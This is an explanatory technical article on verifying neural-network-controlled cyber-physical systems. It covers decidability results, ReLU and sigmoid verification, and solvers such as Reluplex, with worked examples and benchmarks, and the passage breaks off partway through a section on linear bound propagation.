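# Decision procedures for cyber-physical systems controlled by neural networks

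## What does it mean to verify a system controlled by a neural network?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls a physical process, such as an aircraft on autopilot, a car on cruise control, or a warehouse robot. In some of these systems, a neural network chooses the control commands. A neural network is a mathematical function whose numerical weights come from training on data. Formal verification means proving by algorithm that the system meets a precisely stated requirement, such as never coming within 500 feet of another aircraft, in every case the requirement covers. The proof must cover both the network and the physics, because whether a left turn prevents a collision depends on how fast the aircraft turns and how far away the other aircraft is.

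The phrase "decision procedures" for such systems comes from the title of a research grant. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave Yasser Shoukry one of its CAREER awards for junior faculty (University of Maryland, *Shoukry Wins NSF CAREER Award*, 2019). The project continued at the University of California, Irvine, from that October and ran until April 2024. According to the abstract on the *CAREER* page of CPS-VO, an online hub for research on cyber-physical systems, Shoukry planned tools that would analyse the software and the physics together, characterise the environments in which a system is sure to work correctly, predict failures while the system runs, and assign blame for them. Shoukry explained in his project slides, also titled *CAREER*, that even a system with a proof can fail where the model behind the proof differs from the real machine. The objectives on his *CAREER*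 poster (2024) no longer mention blame, but include training networks with provable guarantees.

### The feedback loop

Engineers call the physical part of the system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as position, speed and heading, and an equation gives the rate at which the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here u is the control input, for instance a commanded acceleration. In a neural network control system (NNCS), a neural network computes u from the state or from quantities derived from it. Each command affects how the plant moves, and the network computes the next command from the resulting state.

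In most designs the network runs at fixed intervals. At times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, it reads the state and computes a command, which the actuators hold constant until the next reading. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) calls this a "sampled-data model". Between readings, the plant obeys the differential equation with u fixed, even if the situation changes. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also considers the limit in which δ shrinks to zero and the network responds at every instant. The difference can matter when comparing tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which developers run their verifiers on shared benchmarks. One of the four tools in it, immrax, handles only continuous feedback, so its results concern a slightly different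 system from the one the other three analyse.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is an example of this kind of loop. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) studies a version in which 45 small networks replace a very large lookup table. Once a second, one of the networks receives the distance to the intruder, the two angles that describe the encounter and the two speeds, and outputs one of five advisories: do nothing, turn weakly left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or turn strongly left or right at 3 degrees per second. The aircraft then turns at that rate for a full second. Which network runs next depends on the advisory just given and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation, so the loop has some memory.

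Much of the early work on these networks dealt with open-loop questions, which concern the network's outputs for a set of inputs and leave out the plant. One well-known property is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn. Bak and Tran point out that such a property does not establish safety, because it doesn't cover how the aircraft responds to the command, and the network may well issue a different advisory a second later. The closed-loop question is whether the two aircraft ever collide. Bak and Tran also found encounters in which the original prototype lets them collide, even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight.

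Many analyses simplify the loop further by treating time as a sequence of steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the next state as

next x = x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ

where F describes how the plant moves by itself, B says how the command enters, and ε is a disturbance that may take any value in a stated set. A proof about this version covers the moments at which the steps fall and nothing in between. Bak and Tran's model also checks for collisions only once a second. They allow speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second for each aircraft, so two aircraft flying head-on can close 2,400 feet between checks, while the collision zone is only 1,000 feet across. That does no harm to a counterexample, because a collision at a checked moment is a collision. A proof of safety would have a hole in it, which, as Bak and Tran note, one can close by enlarging the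 starting set to allow for the motion between checks.

### What a specification contains

Akinwande and colleagues define a specification by a set I of initial states, a goal set G, a set A(t) of unsafe states at each step t, and a horizon of T steps.

Avoid: for every t from 0 to T, no trajectory from I is in A(t).

Reach: for every start x in I there is some t from 0 to T at which the trajectory from x is in G.

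Researchers usually call an avoid property a safety property. A reach property allows trajectories from different starting states to arrive at different times, and it allows a trajectory to leave again after arriving. An engineer who wants the system to arrive and stay has to specify that separately.

The competition benchmarks include safety properties, reachability properties and combinations of the two. In one safety benchmark, a cart on a spring, with a rotating weight as its actuator, must keep its four state variables between -2 and 2 for 20 seconds. In a reachability benchmark, a simple model of a car must reach a small goal region within 10 seconds. A reach-avoid benchmark combines the two requirements: a robot that starts near the point (3, 3) must be in a square around the origin at the sixth second without ever touching a square obstacle directly between them. The property often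 has to hold for more than every starting state. The car must reach its goal for every value of a small error term in its acceleration, and in a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, the property must hold whichever of several accelerations the pilot chooses in response to an advisory.

All of these have a time limit. Bak and Tran pose the ACAS Xu problem without one, so a path is unsafe if it starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and ends inside the collision zone after any number of seconds. Unbounded questions are closer to what a passenger would want to know, but they need other methods, because a computation that follows the system forward step by step has no set point at which to stop.

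*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes forward properties, which concern all trajectories from a given initial set, from backward properties, which describe the set of initial states from which safe trajectories can start. Describing this set is similar to Shoukry's aim of characterising the environments in which a system works.

### The cruise control benchmark

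The adaptive cruise control problem in Sasaki and colleagues' report is realistic enough to show everything a specification has to pin down. Two cars drive in a line, and a network controls the one behind. At time zero the car in front starts to brake. The initial ranges, in metres and metres per second, are these:

| | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
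| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

Both cars obey the same equations. Speed is the rate of change of position, acceleration a is the rate of change of speed, and the actual acceleration lags behind the commanded one, c:

da/dt = -2a + 2c - 0.0001 v²

The last term stands for air drag. The lead car's command is c = -2 throughout. The following car's command comes from a network with five layers of 20 neurons, which takes in the set speed (30), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. It runs every 0.1 seconds, which makes 50 commands in the 5 seconds that the specification covers. Throughout those 5 seconds the distance between the cars must satisfy

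distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × (speed of the following car)

At the start the distance is somewhere between 79 and 100 metres, and the right-hand side is about 52.

The benchmark's stated purpose is to check for a collision, but its formula also rules out following too closely. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second violates it when 50 metres behind the lead car. The scenario is undemanding, however. A rough calculation from the equations above shows the lead car losing about 9 metres per second over the 5 seconds, so a following car that held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind in the worst case. The network would have to speed the car up to violate the formula. A proof of this specification does not cover harder braking by the lead car or anything that happens after the 5 seconds.

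### What counts as a proof

Simulating the cruise controller can give good evidence that it keeps the distance, but it does not prove that it does so from every start in the ranges. Four of the starting quantities vary, so testing 100 values of each takes 100 million runs. Even if all of these runs keep the distance, infinitely many starts between neighbouring test points remain untested, and a network's output can change sharply enough for a thin band of bad starts to lie between them. A bound on how much the outcome of a run can change when its start changes slightly would make it possible to cover these gaps by calculation, but that bound is also a claim about all starts and needs its own proof.

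Running the network can amount to a proof when the number of cases is finite. Bak and Tran build on input quantization, in which a preprocessing step rounds the network's inputs to a fixed grid before the network runs. A computer can then go through every possible rounded input, whatever the size or architecture of the network. The proof applies only to the system with the rounding step, and the method works only for networks with few inputs, since the number of grid points multiplies with each additional input.

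The field borrows its general terms from logic. *Decision Procedures* (Kroening and Strichman, 2016), a standard textbook, defines them for procedures that check whether a formula is valid, meaning true under every assignment of values to its variables. The claim "from every allowed start the distance stays safe" is similar, because it must hold for every allowed start. A procedure is sound if the formula is valid whenever the procedure returns "valid". It is complete if it always stops and returns "valid" whenever the formula is valid. A decision procedure for a class of formulas is sound and complete for every formula in that class. A class is decidable if it has a decision procedure.

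Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that answers "don't know" to everything is sound, and one that answers "valid" to everything is complete. Verifiers for safety-critical systems are built to be sound, so that they never call an unsafe system safe, and sacrifice completeness only when necessary. For broad classes of closed-loop systems this is unavoidable, because no decision procedure can exist. Kroening and Strichman remark that completeness is a matter of degree, since an incomplete procedure may well settle most of the questions it is used for.

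Soundness usually rests on over-approximation. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, from any allowed initial state. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) defines it recursively, starting from the initial set. The set at step t + 1 contains the states that the closed loop reaches in one step from the set at step t. For nonlinear systems, the exact sets are too hard to compute, so tools compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. For a reach property, the larger set must lie entirely within the goal.

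A system may be safe even if its computed range includes unsafe values. Suppose that four seconds into the cruise control scenario, the true distances run from 70 to 95 metres and the safe distance is 52. A computed range of 60 to 105 proves that the system is safe at that moment. A range of 45 to 120 is also correct, but it doesn't show whether the system is safe, because the values below 52 may come from real trajectories or only from overestimation in the calculation.

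That is why a verifier has three possible verdicts where a decision procedure has two. Verified means that the tool has a proof for all allowed starts. Falsified means that it has found an allowed start from which the system definitely breaks the specification. Unknown covers everything else, including timeouts. CORA, one of the tools in the competition, first simulates random runs. If one of them breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds because, in Sasaki and colleagues' words, "simulations are not sound". A simulator rounds numbers and takes finite time steps, so the run it produces may not be one that the equations allow. If no run fails, CORA attempts a proof. On a spacecraft docking benchmark, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed sets grew too fast over the 40 seconds to prove anything, so the verdict was unknown. The spacecraft model may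 still be safe, and a tighter computation might prove it. The usual next step is to split the set of starts into smaller pieces and try again on each.

### A one-variable example

The smallest useful example has a single state variable x, moves in steps, and has a network with two neurons. Both use the activation function ReLU, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. It is the commonest activation function in this field, and it makes a network's output piecewise linear. The network and the loop are

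N(x) = ReLU(-x) - ReLU(x)

next x = x + 0.5 N(x)

The system may start anywhere between -1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if |x| exceeds 2. The true next state is 0.5x.

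## Can the question be decided at all?

The network in the one-variable example outputs -x, so every step halves the state, and a system that starts between -1 and 1 never gets near 2. This short argument proves the claim for all time, but a decision procedure would have to settle every system in its class, including those where nobody can see a pattern. Whether such a procedure exists depends on the activation function, whether there is a plant in the loop, and whether time is bounded.

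### ReLU networks on their own

The open-loop question is whether some allowed input produces an output in a given set. That set usually contains outputs the network should never produce, so a yes answer means the network has a fault. If linear inequalities describe both the allowed inputs and the output set, and every activation is a ReLU, a decision procedure exists and is easy to state.

Each ReLU is either off, when it outputs zero, or on, when it passes its input through. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function, and the conditions for that pattern to occur are linear inequalities. Suppose we ask whether the example network can output 1.5 or more for some x between -1 and 1. If the first neuron is on and the second is off, x lies between -1 and 0 and the output is -x, which is at most 1. If the first is off and the second is on, x lies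 between 0 and 1 and the output is also -x, which is never positive. The other two patterns occur only at x = 0, where the output is 0, so the network cannot output 1.5 or more.

Checking each pattern with linear programming takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. But the number of patterns doubles with every neuron. A ReLU network with 100 neurons, the size of the cruise controller, has about 10^30 patterns.

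Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the ReLU solver Reluplex, claimed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in both halves of their proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). One half shows that the problem is in NP, which means that every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For this problem, that short proof is the pattern of sides, with one bit per neuron, and a single linear program checks it. Guessing the pattern instead of the faulty input helps because an input is a real number, with no obvious limit on how many digits it needs.

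The other half is hardness: a fast procedure for networks would also solve Boolean satisfiability, the standard hard problem in NP. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, made of clauses such as (a or not b or c), all of which must be true. Give a network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. The following construction then works:

- For each variable a, compute ReLU(a - 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 - a). This is the distance from a to 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when a is exactly 0 or exactly 1.
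- For each clause, add a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause above, ReLU(b - a - c) does this.
- Let the network's output be the sum of the distances minus the sum of the clause neurons.

The output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so the network can reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. Without the distance terms, setting every input to 0.5 would switch off every three-part clause neuron and make any such formula look solvable. Sälzer and Lange had to fix the step in the original proof that forces real inputs to whole values. The construction has only one hidden layer, and they show that the problem is already NP-hard for one-layer networks with simple specifications.

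NP-completeness describes the worst case. Nobody knows a polynomial-time procedure for all such questions, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but solvers can still be fast on many networks. Proving that a network is safe may also be harder than proving that it has a fault. A fault has a short proof, but nobody knows how to give every fault-free network a short proof that it has no faults. In bad cases, the only available proof may be a list of cases too long to write down.

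### Smooth activations

Many controllers use the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)), or the closely related tanh. These curves have no straight pieces, so there are no sides to guess. The natural fallback is Alfred Tarski's decision procedure for all statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". It covers polynomials of any degree, but not e^x. In the 1950s, Tarski asked whether a decision procedure still exists when the exponential function is added, and the problem was still open in 2023.

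The difficulty arises when a verification question depends on whether an expression containing exponentials is greater than zero, and its value is exactly zero. A computer can calculate more and more digits, which will eventually show that a value such as 0.0003 is positive. No number of digits can prove that a value is exactly zero, so that case requires an algebraic proof. Such a proof can always be found for polynomials, but nobody has ruled out that some expressions with exponentials equal zero by a coincidence that no known rule explains.

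Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is roughly that exponentials have no algebraic relations beyond those that follow from rules such as e^(a+b) = e^a e^b. More precisely, it concerns any n numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients, not all zero, adds up to zero. The conjecture is that among these n numbers and their n exponentials, there are at least n that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects. Logicians have proved that if the conjecture is true, the language with exponentials is decidable.

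Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, brought this result to neural networks. They show how to write an open-loop question about a sigmoid network with rational weights as a formula in the language with exponentials. Such questions are therefore decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. (Their tool itself works differently, by turning the network into a system of differential equations.)

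For networks with one hidden layer, the question can be decided without assuming Schanuel's conjecture. Consider a neuron that computes σ(2y - 3w) from two inputs y and w. If Y stands for e^(-y) and W for e^(-w), the neuron's output is 1/(1 + Y²/W³), which has no exponentials. An interval for y becomes an interval for Y, and fractional weights become whole numbers after rescaling the inputs by a common denominator. The result is a statement about polynomials, which Tarski's procedure can decide. The substitution fails with a second hidden layer because the exponents then contain the outputs of other sigmoids.

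The theorem requires e^b to be rational for every hidden neuron with bias b, and e raised to the rescaled ends of each input interval must also be rational. Ivanov and colleagues call this assumption mild because arbitrarily small changes to the parameters can satisfy it. But floating-point numbers are rational, and e raised to any nonzero rational power is irrational, so a network with floating-point biases meets the condition only if those biases are all zero. The theorem therefore usually applies only to a very close approximation of the network that someone wants to verify.

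Could there be some cleverer route for deeper networks that avoids Tarski's problem? For networks that mix certain activations, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, show that there isn't. A decision procedure for these networks would also solve Tarski's problem. Their proof builds the logarithm out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

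ln x = σ⁻¹(x) - 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(ReLU(x) + 1)

where the last term is an activation function called NLReLU. Logarithms give multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. Multiplication and logarithms together define the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), and earlier work by the logicians Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that deciding statements about this function is enough to decide those about e^x.

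The proof needs sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU together, and NLReLU is rare in practice. Isac and colleagues list removing it from the proof as future work. So for networks with only sigmoids, their result shows that verification is no harder than Tarski's problem, but not that it is as hard.

### Closed loops without a time limit

With a plant in the loop and no limit on time, reachability is undecidable even for ReLU networks. Researchers already knew that it is undecidable for sufficiently complicated plants with no controller at all. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that it is still undecidable when the plant only copies the controller's output into the next state.

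Their proof uses a two-counter machine, which is about the smallest programming language there is. A program is a numbered list of lines, and its only memory is two counters that hold whole numbers from zero upwards. A line can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (leaving it at 0 if it is already there), or jump to another line if a counter is 0. The last line is STOP. Here is a program with three lines:

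- Line 0: add 1 to the first counter.
- Line 1: if the second counter is 0, jump to line 0.
- Line 2: STOP.

If we write a configuration as (line, first counter, second counter), the run goes (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. The second counter is always 0, so the program never stops. This case is easy, but two-counter machines can imitate any computer program, and Marvin Minsky proved that no algorithm can determine for every two-counter machine whether it stops.

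Schilling and Zimmermann construct a ReLU network that takes in a configuration and outputs the next one. It first has to detect which line is current. If p is the current line number and ℓ the number of some particular line, then

a = ReLU(1 - ReLU(p - ℓ) - ReLU(ℓ - p))

is 1 when p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number p. With this switch, each kind of line takes only a little arithmetic. If c is the counter that the line refers to:

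- To add 1, replace c by c + a and p by p + a.
- To subtract 1, replace c by ReLU(c - a) and p by p + a.
- To jump to line m if c is 0, compute z = ReLU(a - c), which is 1 only if the line is current and the counter is 0. Then replace p by p + a + (m - ℓ - 1)z.

When a is 0, each of these formulas leaves the values unchanged. The network can therefore compute the formulas for all lines in parallel, add the results, and subtract the surplus copies of the old values. A program with k lines needs k - 1 blocks of formulas, one for each line except STOP, so there are k - 2 surplus copies. Once the program reaches STOP, every switch is 0 and the configuration no longer changes.

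The network computes one step of the program, the plant copies the result back, and the network computes the next step. The only initial state is (0, 0, 0), and the target is any state whose line number is that of STOP. The control system reaches the target if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such systems would therefore decide which programs stop, and Minsky proved that no algorithm can do that.

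The systems in this proof are small by most measures. The network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, although its layers get wider as the program gets longer. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The corresponding control system has three state variables, and deciding whether it ever reaches its target would settle Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742.

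Schilling and Zimmermann also reduce the six hidden layers to one. They place the layers side by side in a single wide layer and have the plant carry the intermediate results from one pass through the loop to the next, so that seven passes replace one. Seven extra state variables act as a clock. A single 1 moves through them, and reaching the target counts only when the 1 is back at its starting position. The question therefore remains undecidable even for networks with one hidden layer, although the numbers of inputs and outputs now grow with the program.

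The question remains undecidable even if the state has a limited range, like the speed of a car, and so can't hold counters that grow forever. A variant of the proof stores the memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in the decimal digits of two numbers between 0 and 0.3. The state then stays within fixed limits, but its precision is unlimited. Limiting both range and precision does make the question decidable, since a deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself. But three 32-bit numbers already have 2^96 combinations, about 8 × 10^28. Finite problems can also be hard in the sense of complexity theory. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that for networks with low-precision integer arithmetic, even some open-loop questions are PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe to be harder than NP-complete.

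### Half a decision procedure

For some plants, the problem is semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm always stops with "yes" when the answer is yes but may run forever when it is no. If the system has a single starting state, the algorithm can simulate it and check whether it reaches the target, provided each step can be computed exactly. If there are infinitely many starting states, the algorithm needs a finite description of all the states the system can be in after k steps. For a ReLU network with a piecewise-linear plant, this description is a finite collection of polyhedra, and the algorithm checks whether any of them intersects the target for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

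Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for the larger class of plants that a finite automaton can describe by reading the binary digits of the numbers involved. This class includes plants that switch between several linear modes, which is enough for some models of adaptive cruise control. The cruise control benchmark is not a switching linear model because its air-drag term contains the square of the speed.

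For safety, confirming that a system reaches a target is less useful than confirming that it doesn't. If the target is a set of unsafe states, the procedure eventually detects every unsafe system, but it runs forever on a safe one, and an observer can't tell whether it is about to find a collision. No other procedure can eventually confirm every safe system, because running the two side by side would then decide the question, which is impossible. This also limits methods that prove safety through certificates, such as sets that the system cannot leave. If a computer can list all the candidate certificates and check each one, some safe systems have no certificate of that kind.

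### Stability

Control engineers often want to know whether a system is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that every trajectory converges to the origin and that trajectories starting close enough to the origin stay close to it. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proves that no algorithm can decide this for all linear plants controlled by ReLU networks.

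This proof borrows an earlier result about saturated linear systems, in which each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and then cuts every component off at -1 and 1. Stability of these systems was already known to be undecidable. Two ReLUs reproduce the cut-off exactly:

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) - ReLU(x - 1) - 1

So a ReLU network can compute the whole step, and the plant again only has to copy.

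Korda's own method searches for a polynomial whose value falls along every trajectory, which would prove stability. If the search fails, one can try again with polynomials of higher degree. For this class, the theorem rules out any formula for calculating in advance how high a degree is enough. With such a formula, an engineer could search up to that degree and conclude from failure that the system is unstable, which would be a decision procedure. For some stable systems, the necessary degree may be enormous, or there may be no suitable polynomial.

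Even so, the method works on examples with up to 50 state variables and on networks with several hundred neurons. This is consistent with undecidability, which means that no single algorithm answers correctly for every system in a class. Undecidability doesn't rule out a proof for any particular system, as the one-variable example shows, or make a proof from a sound tool less reliable. The undecidability proofs also use systems built to simulate computer programs, with weights chosen for that purpose. Trained controllers may well be easier to verify, though none of these theorems shows that they are. Undecidability does imply that a sound verifier for unbounded time must leave some systems unsettled, however much computing power it has.

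### Ways out

The most common remedy is to limit the number of steps. If the plant is piecewise linear, T steps of the loop are equivalent to a chain of T copies of the network and plant, which is itself a piecewise-linear function. Deciding whether the system can become unsafe within T steps is then the same kind of problem as verifying a network alone, and it is also NP-complete. The problem is decidable but can be very large, since a controller with 100 ReLUs that runs 50 times gives a chain with 5,000 ReLUs.

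Verification becomes harder when the environment can respond in several ways and the specification distinguishes between them. For example, a specification might require that, whatever the wind does in the next second, some course remains from which the robot can reach its goal a second later. Bounded versions of branching-time temporal logic express such properties over a fixed number of steps. Verifying them is PSPACE-hard, because the alternation of "whatever happens" and "some course" can encode logical formulas with alternating quantifiers. The best known upper bound is coNEXPTIME, a class in which a counterexample may be exponentially long. If the environment has b possible responses at each step, checking all of them over k steps takes about b^k copies of the constraints. Checking only that the system is never unsafe within k steps avoids this growth, because one unsafe path is enough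 to refute the property.

Restricting the plant helps when combined with a time limit, but the copying plant shows that it is not enough alone. If a polynomial gives the next state and the network uses ReLUs, questions about any fixed number of steps can be written in Tarski's language and are decidable. Aircraft don't meet the polynomial condition because their positions depend on the sine and cosine of the heading. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that real arithmetic with the sine, the exponential and two particular constants is undecidable.

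Most tools for realistic plants can therefore return "unknown". *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) presents such an analysis for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system with 45 networks. The analysis over-approximates both the aircraft's motion and the networks' outputs, and it covers every instant, including those between commands. An encounter starts when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet and ends when it leaves that range. The analysis stops after 20 seconds, the estimated length of an encounter at the chosen speeds. If the computed sets stay clear of the collision zone, the system is safe for those 20 seconds; otherwise, the result is "unknown".

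The last remedy deals directly with ties by accepting a small numerical tolerance. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke developed this idea under the name delta-decidability. The user chooses a small positive number δ and describes a violation as a formula in which every variable has a bounded range. The procedure then returns either "unsatisfiable", meaning that no violation exists under the original constraints, or "delta-satisfiable", meaning that one exists once every constraint is loosened by δ. If only the loosened formula has a solution, either answer is correct, so the procedure never has to detect an exact tie.

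In the one-variable example, the state after one step is at most 0.5. Suppose the unsafe states are those above 0.5 and δ is 0.01. The system is safe, but it comes within 0.01 of being unsafe, so the procedure may report a possible violation. If the unsafe states are instead those above 2, the procedure must return "unsatisfiable". The tolerance can therefore cause false alarms but never a false proof of safety. That seems reasonable, since few engineers would want to rely on a margin smaller than their sensors' error.

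The solver dReal implements this approach for formulas with functions such as sine and exponential, and dReach extends it to systems that combine differential equations with discrete switches. The approach works for any function that a computer can calculate to whatever precision is needed. Because sigmoids meet this condition, Ivanov and colleagues conclude that open-loop questions about sigmoid networks of any depth are delta-decidable, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true. Isac and colleagues cite a related result that finding the range of a network's outputs within an error tolerance is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. The difference between the two kinds of network therefore largely disappears when an approximate answer is enough. Ivanov and colleagues found that dReach didn't scale well enough for their case studies, so they used Flow*, a tool that over-approximates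 and isn't guaranteed to reach a verdict.

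## How is a question about the network alone decided?

Checking every on/off pattern would decide any open-loop question about a ReLU network, but one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has 300 ReLUs, or about 2 × 10^90 patterns. Practical procedures give the same guarantee but rule out huge numbers of patterns at once. Some use a linear-constraint solver to search for an input that violates the property, and consider a ReLU's on and off cases separately only when the search can't proceed otherwise. Others compute bounds on the output and divide the problem into smaller ones where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

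The one-variable network N(x) = ReLU(-x) - ReLU(x) is small enough to work through by hand. The left ReLU, ReLU(-x), is on when x is negative, and the right ReLU, ReLU(x), is on when x is positive. Suppose the question is whether N(x) + x can be -0.2 or less for some x between -1 and 1. It can't, because N(x) is always -x and the sum is always 0, but a verifier has to work that out from the two ReLUs.

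### Search with a linear solver

A linear programming solver finds values that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. It cannot handle a ReLU directly, because a ReLU is not linear. Each ReLU can be written as a choice between two linear cases and given to a logic solver, but such solvers tend to try the combinations one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, so that the search can violate a ReLU temporarily and repair the violation later.

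Reluplex gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and its output. In the example, let a = -x and A be the input and output of the left ReLU, and b = x and B those of the right one. The solver wants s = A - B + x to be at most -0.2. One possible run starts like this:

- Every variable is 0, so s is too high. The solver raises B to 0.2, which brings s down to -0.2.
- The linear constraints now hold, but the right ReLU has input 0 and output 0.2. The solver repairs it by raising b to 0.2, which also raises x to 0.2.
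- That puts s back at 0. The solver raises B to 0.4, and the right ReLU is wrong again.

After five repairs, x has reached 1, the end of its range, and s is still 0. Katz and colleagues' implementation splits after five repairs of the same ReLU, treating on and off as separate cases. If the right ReLU is on, x is at least 0, so the left ReLU is off and s = 0 - x + x = 0. If the right ReLU is off, x is at most 0, so the left ReLU is on and s = -x - 0 + x = 0. Both cases contradict s ≤ -0.2, so the answer is no.

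Two ReLUs have four on/off patterns, but two cases were enough, because the other two patterns occur only at x = 0. Reluplex reduces the number of cases by recalculating the ranges of other variables whenever one range shrinks. Once a ReLU's input can no longer change sign, Reluplex doesn't have to split the problem into on and off cases for that ReLU. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often needed to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs.

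Some questions need no splits. To find out whether N(x) can reach 0.5, the solver raises A to 0.5, repairs the left ReLU by raising a to 0.5, and gets x = -0.5. Every constraint now holds, so the network outputs 0.5 at x = -0.5.

### Reluplex on the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each has six hidden layers and gives every advisory a score, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. These are the main properties they checked:

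| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
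| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises that again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

They also proved three more properties of this kind, each for a single network. The 35 counterexamples were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault. The network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace, as simulations had already suggested. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address the fault.

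This was slow work by today's standards. The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits. Still, the splits were nested only 47 deep on average, out of a possible 300, so the search skipped nearly all of the patterns. The size of the input region mattered a great deal. For one input point, proving that no change of up to 0.01 in any input alters the advisory took 6 seconds. Allowing changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours. (All of these runs used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle affect them.)

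### Learning from contradictions

When a case leads to a contradiction, the solver can identify which splits caused it. Katz and colleagues give the example of eight nested splits where the contradiction comes from the fifth. Reluplex can then undo the last three at once, because no choice at those splits would have removed the contradiction.

Conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind modern solvers for Boolean logic, also records the cause of each contradiction. If a contradiction follows just from ReLU 12 being on and ReLU 40 being off, the solver records that combination and never again tries a pattern that contains it, which rules out a quarter of all patterns.

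NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, applies this to neural networks. According to the tool descriptions in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it combines clause learning with a check that over-approximates the network to see whether the current guesses are still possible. It also runs without tuning, which is unusual in this field. Marabou, the direct successor of Reluplex, keeps the simplex core and delays handling the nonlinear parts for as long as possible, as König (2025) describes in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. It also deduces facts about the activation functions that simplify them, and it accepts sigmoids and max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values.

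Shoukry's project combines logic and optimization in a similar way. In satisfiability modulo convex programming, which he developed with colleagues, a logic solver chooses a side for every yes-or-no decision, and a convex solver checks whether the resulting constraints have a common solution. If they don't, the convex solver searches for a small subset that already conflicts, which the logic solver adds to its rules. Convex constraints include linear ones and others, such as staying within a certain distance of a point. The opposite of a convex constraint usually isn't convex, so the method can require a robot to stay inside a disc but not outside one. Obstacles therefore have to be polygons, where being outside means being beyond at least one of the sides. ReLUs fit easily because both of their cases are linear.

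PeregriNN, which Haitham Khedr, James Ferlez and Shoukry published in 2021, is designed for ReLU networks. It relaxes every ReLU to a set of linear constraints and uses the convex solver to find the solution in which the ReLUs' outputs differ least from their true values. If all the outputs match, the solution is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the ReLUs whose outputs differ are candidates for splitting. The objective also pushes the largest errors towards the input, so that PeregriNN can fix those ReLUs early.

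### Straight lines above and below

Linear bound propagation encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the input instead of searching for a particular input. These functions are easy to minimise and maximise over a box.

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output is z, and if u ≤ 0, the output is 0. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is called unstable, and its output satisfies

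αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

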